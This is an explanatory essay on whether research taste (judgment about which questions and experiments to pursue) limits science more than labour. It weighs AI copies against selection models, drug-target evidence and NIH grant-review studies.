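# Research taste as the scarce input in science: the argument, the models and the evidence from AI systems

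## The claim that good choices, not labour, limit science

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results, and what to conclude from the results. Scientists have long discussed it in career advice, and more recently it has become a point of dispute in forecasts about artificial intelligence. A company with an AI model that can do research tasks can run many copies of it at once, and some forecasters expect those copies to speed up science enormously. A common objection is that the copies would supply labour but good judgment would stay scarce, and without it they would waste most of their effort.

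### The research loop

Empirical research runs in a loop. A researcher chooses a question, chooses an experiment that bears on it, runs the experiment, interprets the result, and uses what they learned to revisit an earlier step. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI, and most or all of them described their work in a similar way.

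One of the tasks Owen discussed with them is a good example. Language models rely on attention, a mechanism that relates each piece of a text to the other pieces. The computation this takes grows roughly with the square of the text's length, so researchers look for "sparse" versions that relate each piece to only some of the others. Anyone who takes this up has already chosen a question, by judging that handling long texts with less computation is worth some months of work and matters more than, say, better training data.

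The researcher then chooses an experiment from many possible sparse patterns and model sizes. One interviewee described the aim as finding an experiment with two distinct possible outcomes, each favouring a different hypothesis. To run it, the researcher swaps the new mechanism into existing code, trains the model a little further and measures how well it performs. This work can be slow. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, and another estimated that debugging, broadly defined, takes up about 70% of coding time.

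If the score drops, the idea may be bad, the code may contain a bug, or the model may be too small to show the benefit. One interviewee mentioned training methods that never worked on small models and now work on large ones. The researcher can drop the idea, look for a bug or pay for a larger run, but the score doesn't show which is right. Finding out often takes a smaller loop of hypotheses and tests inside the first.

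Six of the eight interviewees stressed that planning and forming hypotheses matter greatly to a project, although these steps take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One pointed out that an unimportant topic makes the whole project less valuable, however well the rest goes. In these accounts, the steps that take the most time are largely different from the steps that determine the value of the work, which explains why the argument about AI arose. The evidence is thin, since it consists of eight people's estimates of their own working habits, and it dates from 2024.

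### What research taste covers

Much of this debate takes place on the web forum LessWrong, whose topic page *Research Taste* defines taste as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. The definition doesn't specify which decisions count as matters of taste.

Richard Hamming argues in *You and Your Research* (1986) that the most important decision is which question to work on. He was a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, where he began asking the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were. About a week later he asked which important problems they were working on. Finally he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and would not lead to anything important, and after that he had to find another table.

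Hamming's notion of importance is narrower than the story suggests, because he counted a problem as important only if there was a reasonable way to attack it. He denied that time travel, teleportation and antigravity were important problems, even though solving them would bring immense rewards. He thought that most great scientists know between ten and twenty important problems for which they are still seeking an attack, and that they drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them.

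Other writers define taste much more broadly. *TastyBench* (2025), an early test of taste in AI models by Parv Mahajan and two co-authors, takes its definition from the AI researchers Chris Olah and Neel Nanda. It covers the intuitions and judgment behind every open-ended decision in a project, wherever there is no obvious way to find the right answer. By this definition, researchers also use taste to decide whether an odd result deserves a week's attention, whether an experiment will distinguish between two explanations, and when to give up.

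Mahajan and his co-authors then divide taste into strategic taste, the *choice of question*, and tactical taste, the *choice of experiment*. The division matters because people learn the two at different speeds. Researchers often find out within hours or days that an experiment was badly designed, but they may take months or years to see that a question was badly chosen. The short note *AI systems with research taste* (2025) makes a similar division for machines and suggests that taste in questions may be much harder to build than taste in experiments.

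A third definition comes from *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, a forum comment about how far AI might improve itself. It defines taste as the skills that determine how much a researcher learns per experiment on average. A group that learns twice as much per experiment as another needs half as many experiments to make the same progress. Researchers with better taste therefore learn more from the same computing power, which is why *TastyBench* treats taste as a multiplier on it.

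The rate is convenient for modelling, but it mixes two abilities. A researcher may learn a lot from each experiment by choosing informative experiments or by drawing more insight from the results. The essay *You Can't Skip Exploration* separates these by making research output depend on throughput (how many experiments get done), modelling efficiency (how much general insight each observation yields) and exploration quality (how informative the chosen experiments are). It treats taste as part of exploration quality. It also compares a chef, who has to come up with good recipes, with a critic, who only has to recognise them. Similarly, an AI system could be decent at judging research proposals but poor at generating them.

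### Novelty, intelligence and technical skill

Novelty is easy to confuse with taste and much easier to achieve, but an experiment may be untried for a good reason. Jason Steiner, who writes about AI and biotechnology, complained that AI research agents were "heavy on novelty, light on insight". He describes taste as recognising what should be done as opposed to what can be done. His verdict on the agents is dated, since he was writing when Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3 were current, but the distinction between novelty and taste holds for any model.

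How much taste depends on general intelligence is less settled. *You Can't Skip Exploration* argues that even a reasoner faster and better than any human, with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, would have to experiment to discover anything new. The essay treats taste as specific to a domain: an untrained person has no instinct for which tests of a new material will be informative, and experts who change fields almost always need time in the new one before they contribute. It accepts that some habits carry over, such as open-mindedness and planning for surprises, and that strong reasoning can improve the choice of experiments. It supports its case with examples but offers no measurements. The question matters because if taste were mostly general reasoning, each more capable model would have more of it without anyone having to teach it.

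Hamming's best example of success without great technical skill is Bill Pfann, who came to him with a vague idea about zone melting, a way of purifying crystals. Pfann knew little mathematics and was not very articulate. Hamming showed him how to run the computers, and Pfann went on to win the prizes of his field. Hamming also thought some people in the Bell Labs mathematics department were far more able than he was, yet they produced less than he did. These are one man's recollections, but they are good evidence that ability is not enough. They are weaker evidence that taste is the missing factor, because Hamming also credits courage, drive and some luck.

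### The objection in five premises

With the terms in place, the objection to AI copies runs as follows.

1. Execution is becoming cheap, and AI companies can copy the systems that do it.
2. Most things a researcher could try are not worth trying, and the means of trying them (computing power, laboratory time, money) are scarce.
3. Some people choose much better than others, and such people are rare.
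4. Adding workers who lack this judgment does not supply it.
5. Current AI systems lack it.

So many copies of such systems would add little to science.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark present a version of this claim as an objection to their own case in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay on how far AI already speeds up AI development. The objection is that choosing which problems to work on matters most, and that without this ability Anthropic's model Claude is a capable assistant that could not drive progress on its own. Steiner accepts nearly the whole argument. He calls the cultivation of taste probably the most important determinant of success in research, and he thinks AI agents mostly get their taste from the people who write their prompts. He makes an exception for fields in which a machine can verify the answers, where he expects scale to beat taste.

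Few people in the debate still dispute the first premise, that carrying out research now takes little human labour. In 2024 all of Owen's interviewees expected the next five years of automation to centre on coding and debugging, but only two expected AI agents to take over the implementation of whole experiments in that time. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code and data. AI systems succeeded about a fifth of the time in 2024 and scored near the top of the scale fifteen months later. Favaro and Clark conclude that carrying out the work now takes almost no human time, though it still takes computing power.

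These figures do not settle a doubt raised by two of the eight people interviewed in 2024, who questioned whether a researcher can hand over the implementation and still keep the understanding. One said that writing the code oneself, and seeing every decision it requires, is part of doing good research on something new. If so, handing over the implementation could slowly weaken the judgment needed to direct it.

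**Wasted attempts.** Favaro and Clark reply mainly to the second premise. They argue that ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Clark has said elsewhere that most AI research is unglamorous "meat and potatoes" engineering, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). Favaro and Clark cite Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and add that the perspiration is being automated.

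Hamming used the same line in 1986. He agreed that steady work gets people surprisingly far, but said that misapplied drive gets them nowhere; he had watched friends who worked at least as hard as he did achieve less. The two readings of Edison are compatible if fields differ. Labour achieves a lot where the next thing to try is fairly obvious and most attempts yield something, but not where attempts are expensive and nearly all of them fail. Which reading applies depends on the hit rate (the share of tried ideas that turn out to have been worth trying) and the cost of each attempt. The arithmetic of search and economic models of how research output depends on labour and experiments both bear on this premise.

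The third premise is that good judges are rare. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* puts the gap between a researcher at the 90th percentile and the very best at perhaps a factor of ten, but this is only an impression. Hamming thought luck could not explain why Einstein and Shannon each did several great things. The premise can be tested against the record of human scientists and reviewers, particularly by checking whether the same people keep choosing well more often than chance would predict.

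The forum comment then uses the rarity of good judges to answer the objection. The best researchers have almost the same brains, genes and years of experience as good ones. If such small differences produce a tenfold gap, human taste is probably far below the highest level possible, and a machine could in time exceed it. A reply to the comment proposes training AI systems to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, more than any human could practise on. The comment's inference fails if luck or the choice of field, rather than taste, produced most of the gap, because the gap would then be no evidence of how far taste can improve.

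Ten thousand copies of one model do not provide ten thousand independent opinions, because they have the same skills and blind spots. *You Can't Skip Exploration* nevertheless gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise over longer periods. Copies can pool what they observe, and together they could gather far more research experience than any person has. They would have to learn from the experiments they run, and much of what existing experts know is tacit and not written down.

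Favaro and Clark give a different answer. They argue that the conclusion doesn't follow even if all five premises are true. Even if Claude never acquires good taste, people who have it can spend their time on direction and leave the rest to Claude, so each of them directs far more work than before. To block this, an objector has to add the premise that one person cannot direct very much work. Anthropic's own experience gives that premise some support, since employees working with AI now generate many more ideas than the company can pursue, and human code review has become a bottleneck. The relevant evidence comes from laboratories where AI agents already do research, and concerns who chooses the direction and how much work one person can direct.

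The last premise, that AI lacks taste, is about current systems and could stop being true. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes how an Anthropic article changed its author's mind. The author had believed that taste would be the hardest ability for machines to acquire, because the internet holds little training data for open-ended judgment and no reliable signal to reward. Favaro and Clark themselves are more cautious. They call taste a human advantage "for now", suggest that AI may acquire it as it learned to explain jokes, and admit that it is unclear whether today's training methods can achieve this. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer.

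Tests of AI models bear directly on this premise, but they differ in their ground truth, or what they count as the right answer. Some compare a model's prediction with the measured outcome of an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares a model's preferences between research proposals with those of experienced researchers. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers later gathered citations. A model could score well on *TastyBench* by learning what researchers in a field tend to cite, and still be unable to predict which of two experiments will work.

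## When more attempts can replace better choices, and when they cannot

Extra AI copies could run more experiments for a research group, propose more ideas to choose from, or give more opinions about which idea is best. Whether their effort would be wasted depends on which of these they do, and in some cases having more copies makes up for mediocre judgment quite well.

### A fixed number of tests

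Suppose an AI company has enough computing power for 50 experiments this month, and 2% of the ideas it could try are worth trying. The expected number of successes is the number of experiments multiplied by the hit rate, or 50 × 0.02 = 1. If 1,000 copies of a model join the project and choose no better than the existing staff, the company still expects one success because it can still run only 50 experiments, and at least 950 of the copies have nothing to run.

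To get two successes, the company has to double the hit rate or pay for another 50 experiments. Copies could make experiments cheaper, for instance by catching bugs before a run starts, but that would only increase the number of tests, not the hit rate. With unlimited computing power, the objection would fail, because 1,000 copies running 50 experiments each would produce about 1,000 successes at the same 2% hit rate.

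Time can also be the fixed budget. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies Amdahl's law, an engineering rule about how much faster a whole process gets when one part speeds up. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The calculation leaves out any effect that better hypotheses have on the other 95%. A group that avoids one doomed experiment may save far more time than it could by brainstorming faster.

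### Choosing from a longer list

Copies that have no experiment to run can still propose ideas, and a group with 50 experiment slots can fill them with better ideas if it has more to choose from. How much this helps depends on the judgment of whoever ranks the ideas.

Assume that the true values of ideas follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation *s*, which measures how widely ideas differ in value. A judge gives each idea a score, and the scores correlate *r* with the true values. At *r* = 0 the scores carry no information, and at *r* = 1 they rank the ideas perfectly. If the group picks the best-scored of *N* ideas, the expected value of its pick exceeds that of an average idea by

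*r* × *s* × *E*(*N*)

where *E*(*N*) is the expected size of the largest of *N* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best score lies about *E*(*N*) standard deviations above the average score, but part of that lead is the judge's error. On average only the fraction *r* of the lead carries over to true value.

The table gives the expected gain over an average idea, in multiples of *s*.

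| Candidates (*N*) | *E*(*N*) | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 2.31 | 3.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.97 | 1.95 | 2.92 | 3.89 |

Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the gain by about 54%. With only 100 candidates, a judge could get the same increase by improving from *r* = 0.40 to about 0.61. Improving from 0.40 to 0.50 raises the gain as much as going from 100 candidates to about 700. A very good judge (*r* = 0.8) choosing among ten candidates does better than a poor one (*r* = 0.2) choosing among a million.

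A modest improvement in judgment can match a large increase in the number of ideas, but more ideas still help. Suppose the company with 50 experiments counts the best 2% of ideas as successes. If 1,000 copies propose one idea each and a judge with *r* = 0.4 picks the top 50, the hit rate is about 9%, compared with 2% if the 50 were chosen at random. That means nearly five successes instead of one. With 10,000 ideas, the same judge gets about eight successes, but a judge with *r* = 0.6 needs only 1,000 ideas to get about as many. So copies without excellent taste can add a good deal, provided that their ideas really differ and someone can rank them better than chance. The objection is too strong if it means that such copies add nothing.

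The normal distribution may be wrong for science, where a few ideas may be worth more than all the others together. Suppose instead that values have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common, and that the share of ideas worth more than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*². The value of the best idea then grows with the square root of *N*, so a hundred times as many candidates makes the best one about ten times as valuable. If a judge's scores are never wrong by more than some fixed factor, say three, the value of the idea the judge picks grows at the same rate. Long lists then matter much more than the table suggests.

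The conclusion reverses if the heavy tail is in the judge's errors. The top score in a very long list then probably belongs to an idea the judge has greatly overrated, and making the list longer can make the choice worse. The outcome depends on how reliably the judge scores the ideas that look best, and a correlation measured on ordinary ideas may be a poor guide to that reliability.

### Screening drugs faster or screening them better

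*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses a similar model to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools for finding drugs improved enormously. New methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year, and DNA sequencing is over a billion times faster than it was in the 1970s.

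In their model, each candidate drug has a score on some test and a true outcome, such as success in patients. The correlation between the two is the test's "predictive validity", the *r* of the formula above. Scannell and Bosley count an expert chemist's gut feelings as a score, alongside laboratory measurements, so the model applies to judgment as well as equipment. A company takes forward only the candidates whose scores pass a threshold. The more candidates it can screen, the higher it can set the threshold. To accept only the top thousandth, it has to screen about a thousand candidates for each one it accepts. Scannell and Bosley are interested in the share of accepted candidates that are truly good.

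Scannell and Bosley varied the correlation and the number of candidates together, first with 1% of candidates truly good and then with one in 100,000. Across much of that range, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the share of good candidates more than screening ten times as many did. More screening brought large gains only when the correlation was already high. At very low correlations, even a several-thousandfold increase made little difference.

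Several weak tests in a row were also a poor substitute for one good test. In one set of calculations, the top tenth of candidates were truly good and the top tenth passed each test. For each good candidate it found, the company had to screen 14 with a single test at *r* = 0.9, 33 with two tests at 0.7, 70 with three tests at 0.6, and about 739 with four tests at 0.3. Just over half of the candidates that passed all four tests at 0.3 were still bad.

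Scannell and Bosley's model shows that a small fall in predictive validity could cancel a huge gain in speed, but not that this happened in the drug industry. They offer their historical account as a hypothesis. They suspect that the best laboratory models of disease lead to good treatments and so become redundant, which leaves researchers working on diseases that have only poor models. They admit that nobody can measure predictive validity precisely, since that would require testing many drug candidates in several models and then in people. When they repeated the analysis with distributions other than the normal, the results were often similar, but not always.

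They think experienced scientists often sense which disease models to trust, but give that sense too little weight against cost, speed and fashion. They argue that scientists should follow it even if that means screening a tenth as many candidates.

### A thousand opinions from one model

Copies can also serve as judges. If 1,000 independent people score the same idea, their random errors largely cancel in the average. Copies of one model learned from the same data, so a misconception in one is probably in the others too. If the errors of any two copies correlate *ρ*, averaging *N* judgments is worth as much as averaging

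*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For 1,000 copies and *ρ* = 0.1 this comes to about 10. A million copies would hardly do better, because the figure never exceeds 1/*ρ*.

Ten independent judgments are still much better than one. If each copy's score is the true value plus a random error, and the score correlates 0.40 with the true value, averaging ten independent scores raises the correlation to about 0.81. That is a bigger gain than going from 100 candidates to a million. But if *ρ* is 0.5, the thousand copies are equivalent to only two independent judges, and the correlation rises to about 0.53. If *ρ* is 0.9, it rises only to about 0.42. Adding copies can improve judgment when their mistakes are mostly random. It helps very little when every copy has learned the same wrong belief from the same papers, and that kind of mistake seems more likely in choosing a research direction.

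A second opinion can do harm. In Scannell and Bosley's model, adding a second test lowers the share of good candidates if that test agrees closely with the first but correlates poorly with the outcome. A panel of AI copies that endorse each other's choices could have this effect while giving the impression of a consensus.

Similarity among copies also reduces the number of candidates, because *N* in the selection formula counts distinct ideas. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study of over 2,000 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay added more new ideas to the pool than each additional AI-generated one, and the gap widened as the pool grew. Admissions essays differ greatly from research proposals, but AI agents in a test called rTaste also converged on the same experiment. The article also cites an analysis of 41 million scientific papers,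 which linked the use of AI tools to a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. That may partly reflect which topics have enough data for AI tools to work on.

People who expect a lot from AI copies can accept all this and still reply that judgment would not stay scarce. Good human judges are rare and nobody can duplicate them, but a company could run as many copies of a good AI judge as it liked. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* makes this argument about researchers in general, saying that once an AI agent can work as an autonomous researcher, only chips and data centres limit how many there are. The essay adds that hiring more humans tends to lower their average quality, because the most able people tend to go into research first. It cites a 2024 estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that this effect has lowered the average ability of US researchers by between 37% and 53%. Adding AI copies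 would not cause this decline, because every copy is equally able.

This is a good reply to the claim that rarity is a permanent obstacle. Correlated errors limit how much copies can improve on one another, but they don't make a good judge worse. If one model reached *r* = 0.8, every laboratory that could afford it would have a judge that good. But the reply works only if such a model exists, and the objection is that no current system is that good. Copying would spread good judgment very quickly, but a model would first have to acquire it some other way. Copying also wouldn't let the company with 50 experiments run any more of them.

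### Cheap and expensive checking

In some fields a test takes so little effort that a low hit rate hardly matters. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, gives mathematics and computer science as the usual examples. An AI agent can write a proof in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and a computer then checks whether it is correct. Program search is similar. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve generates many candidate algorithms, scores them automatically and produces new variants from the best. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes a prototype that generates and scores thousands of variations of a program in parallel.

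In this kind of search, a thousand bad attempts waste little effort, and a system can find a good answer with little prior information about where it lies. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that such methods have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. These are real scientific results and strong evidence that more attempts can replace better choices when checking takes almost no effort.

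More attempts can replace better choices of experiment, but not the choice of which question to study. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving. Alex Davies, who leads work on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next. Understanding the discoveries may also become a bottleneck. His colleague Thang Luong expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing results faster than people can review them.

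Zitnik writes that each test in biomedical research is slow, costly and only partially informative. Automated laboratories help with some of this, but Google DeepMind points out that cells still need time to grow. Automatic scores are also less informative in laboratory science. When AlphaEvolve searches for a new catalyst, its best-scoring candidates are only leads, because someone still has to make the material and measure it. The score is an imperfect judge, like those in the table.

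Two uses of Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes and ranks hypotheses, show how much depends on the choice of hypothesis when tests are expensive. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a feature in *Nature*, describes how the doctoral student Anna Pertl used it to look for ways to attack MYC, a protein that is overactive in most cancers. She and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting the system, which had misunderstood the question. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, an idea the laboratory had never considered. Some weeks later Pertl repeated the request with the deadlines and budget of a doctorate, and Co-Scientist, though it produced ideas easily, found none that was viable within those limits.

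In the other story, the machine did better. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two from his own reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Co-Scientist got only one more test than Peltz, so any real advantage must come mostly from better choices. But five drugs is a very small sample. If two of the five work and chance alone decides who picks which, both will be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. The story also comes from Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in it.

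Where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can still improve each experiment. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can compare earlier results with the proposed hypotheses on a scale no individual could match, and so improve the design of the next experiment. In the arithmetic above, this raises the hit rate and leaves the number of tests unchanged.

AI research falls somewhere in the middle. The Google economist Mihai Codreanu, interviewed in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), said that computational fields can complete the whole research loop on a computer. They are still limited by things such as access to computing power, the cost of large simulations, and the supply of good data and benchmarks. A company can try many small training runs, so copies with ordinary judgment could achieve a lot there. It can do far fewer of the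 largest runs, and the value of some ideas becomes clear only at that scale.

### The backlog of untested hypotheses

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked scientists where their work gets stuck. The study, by Google and Google DeepMind with MIT FutureTech, combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised AI models. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and the study concludes that bottlenecks are moving downstream, to physical experiments and validation.

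Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a survey of 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog had grown. Of those who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that physical experiments and data collection were the most common answer to what limits progress most, at 24% of answers overall and 30% in the physical sciences and engineering.

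This suggests that many of these scientists have more ideas than they can test. DeepTech illustrates this with an invented research group that comes up with 10 worthwhile projects a month and can test 8. If AI raises the number of projects to 100 but testing capacity only to 10, the group completes a quarter more tests and leaves 90 projects untested each month. Using more copies of the AI to generate hypotheses would mostly add to the untested projects.

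It is less clear that judgment is scarce too. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, though he suspects that many are worth considering. Their quality matters because the gain from choosing well is proportional to *s*, the spread in value between ideas. If the waiting hypotheses are all about equally good, a laboratory can test them in any order, and the scarce input is bench time. If a few are far better than the rest, a judge who can pick them out is very valuable, and more so as the queue grows. Gamble sees the backlog as this kind of selection problem. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help with selection too, for example by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Gamble thinks the hard part is deciding how to weigh these against each other.

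There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on the survey. The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented, as Hall points out. The answers are impressions rather than counts of hypotheses or experiments. Most of the scientists did not report a growing backlog, and about three quarters named something other than physical experiments and data collection as their main constraint.

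The survey also suggests that AI is affecting which questions scientists choose. Most respondents said it broadened research agendas, but nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. DeepTech reports that fewer than 30% had become more willing to take on risky, unexplored topics because of AI. Choosing safer projects makes sense for a scientist with little time to check results, since a question with plenty of data and a clear test is easier to finish. But if many scientists choose this way, the extra labour will go to the questions that are easiest to check, which may not be the most important ones.

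## How well human scientists choose what to try

The objection's third premise, that good judges are rare and valuable, could be wrong in two ways. Choosing well might make little difference to results, or it might make a large difference but hardly anyone can do it in advance. The best evidence on how much choice matters comes from drug development, where companies record what they tried and most of it fails, and the best evidence on foresight comes from grant review, where scientists score projects before anyone carries them out.

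### How much the choice of drug target matters

A drug usually acts on a target, most often a protein, that its developers believe plays a part in a disease. If they are wrong, the drug will fail however well they design it.

In 2011 the drug company AstraZeneca changed its research strategy after several poor years. Its staff had reviewed the company's projects from 2005 to 2010 and later published the results as *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014). *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) reports that an unusually large number of the company's drugs passed Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, but a disproportionate number then failed in Phase II, which tests whether a drug works. In 40% of the projects that ended because the drug didn't work, the team lacked either clear data linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal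 model.

Managers had judged teams by how many compounds they had in testing, so teams had a reason to advance any compound that met a minimal standard. Some back-up drugs, meant to replace a lead drug if it failed, were only slight variations on it. One project had seven back-ups, and all seven failed because of the same toxic effect.

Under the new strategy, teams had to satisfy themselves about the target, the tissue, safety, the choice of patients and commercial potential. The share of candidate drugs that got from nomination to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* (2018) gives an industry average of 6%.

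AstraZeneca changed many things at once, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from better targets. *Six decades of evidence*, a contribution to a debate about why drugs fail, lists several of the changes, including those in safety assessment, patient selection and the modelling of how drugs behave in the body. The company also started from a bad period, when some improvement was likely anyway, and its own employees reported the figures. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that the data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that novel biology would be a better test.

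The higher success rate did not produce more drugs. According to PharmaTimes, the company studied far fewer molecules than before but sent about as many into Phase III. If it had become stricter without judging better, it would probably have lost some good drugs along with the bad. The steady number entering Phase III suggests either that its judgment improved or that the projects it gave up were worth very little. Either way, it saved the cost of many projects that would have failed.

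Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, compared drug programmes across the whole industry. They checked 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease, taken from a commercial database, to see whether human genetics linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. Such a link is unusually good evidence that the gene helps to cause the disease. About 7% of the pairings had one, and these were 2.6 times as likely as the rest to get from Phase I to the market. About 10% of all drug programmes in trials win approval, so this implies success rates of very roughly 23% with genetic support and 9% without it.

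The advantage was smallest in Phase I and largest in Phases II and III, which test whether a drug works, as one would expect if genetic evidence points to targets that contribute to the disease. For single-gene diseases, where the responsible gene is less in doubt, the ratio was 3.7.

However, researchers found most of these genetic links after the drug programmes had begun, so few companies had chosen a target because of them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a company would gain by following genetic evidence from the start. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* notes the same limit in earlier studies of this kind. King, Davis and Degner (2019) partly address it in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, where they found that genetic evidence also predicts later successes for single-gene diseases.

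A genetic link is also far from enough to make a gene a good drug target. Before 2020, large genetic surveys had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes, but only one target of a marketed diabetes drug had support from those surveys alone. Genetic evidence is much more useful for sorting targets that companies already think are promising than for finding good new ones.

Drug companies have made little use of genetic evidence, even for sorting candidates. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for 4.8% of the pairings of drug target and disease now in trials and 4.2% of those no longer in development, a difference that could be due to chance. This is partly because of delay. When a genetic discovery did prompt a drug programme, the first trial came 13 years later on average.

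The choice of target thus seems to change the success rate by a factor of two or more. This strongly supports the idea that choice matters. It supports much more weakly the idea that good choices need a rare kind of person, because anyone can look up a genetic link in a database and AstraZeneca's five conditions are a checklist.

### What reviewers' scores predict

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, asks panels of scientists to score grant applications. It converts each score to a percentile, where 0 is best, and funds applications roughly in that order until the money runs out. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared the percentiles of more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 with the publications, citations and patents that followed.

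Among grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, those with scores one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. These figures are adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution, because reviewers could otherwise have seemed perceptive merely by favouring well-known scientists, whom others would cite anyway. About three quarters of the link between scores and citations remained after the adjustments, so the reviewers had seen something in the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

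Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now funds few applications outside that range. Among these grants, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 17% led to no citations.

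These results are compatible. Grants in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations on average, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% drop is about 43 citations, which is easy to detect with 130,000 grants but small compared with the variation between grants.

Both teams also found that scores were most informative at the very top. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, grants with a percentile of 2 or better earned more citations than the rest, but between 3 and 20 a better score made no clear difference. Li and Agha estimate that a grant scored near 0 produces about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than a grant scored near 10. That difference is about as large as the total number of such papers the average grant produces.

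### Why studies of funded grants understate foresight

Researchers restrict these studies to funded grants because scientists who receive no money produce less, whatever the merit of their idea, and including them would make reviewers look better than they are. But the restriction also removes the proposals reviewers liked least, which makes their judgment look worse.

Suppose scores and later output both follow a bell curve and correlate 0.40 among all applicants. Among the top fifth by score, the correlation would be only about 0.20, because scores in that group differ much less while luck varies as much as before. By the same calculation, the correlation of about 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found in their narrower range of scores corresponds to about 0.19 among all applicants. This correction is rough because it assumes that the rejected projects would have followed the same pattern,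 and because citations don't follow a bell curve.

NIH officials sometimes fund applications despite poor scores, and about 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data had a percentile worse than 50. These grants did better than their scores suggested, presumably because the officials had seen some other merit in them. Their success makes a poor score look less meaningful than it would be for an ordinary application.

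Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can recognise seriously flawed proposals, but point out that a funder that can afford only one application in ten has to choose between good ones. They suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% and that the funder then choose among these by lottery or according to its own priorities. Research taste involves much the same problem, since an experienced scientist rarely has to choose between a sound idea and a hopeless one. The uncorrected figure is therefore a fair guide to how well reviewers make the hardest choices, though not to how much they know.

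Citations are also an imperfect standard, because a good score from reviewers may partly predict what will be popular in the field. The link between scores and patents is some evidence that reviewers can recognize more than future popularity.

### How far reviewers agree

Researchers can also test reviewers without waiting for results, by giving several of them the same application. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree about quality in either their scores or their written critiques. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

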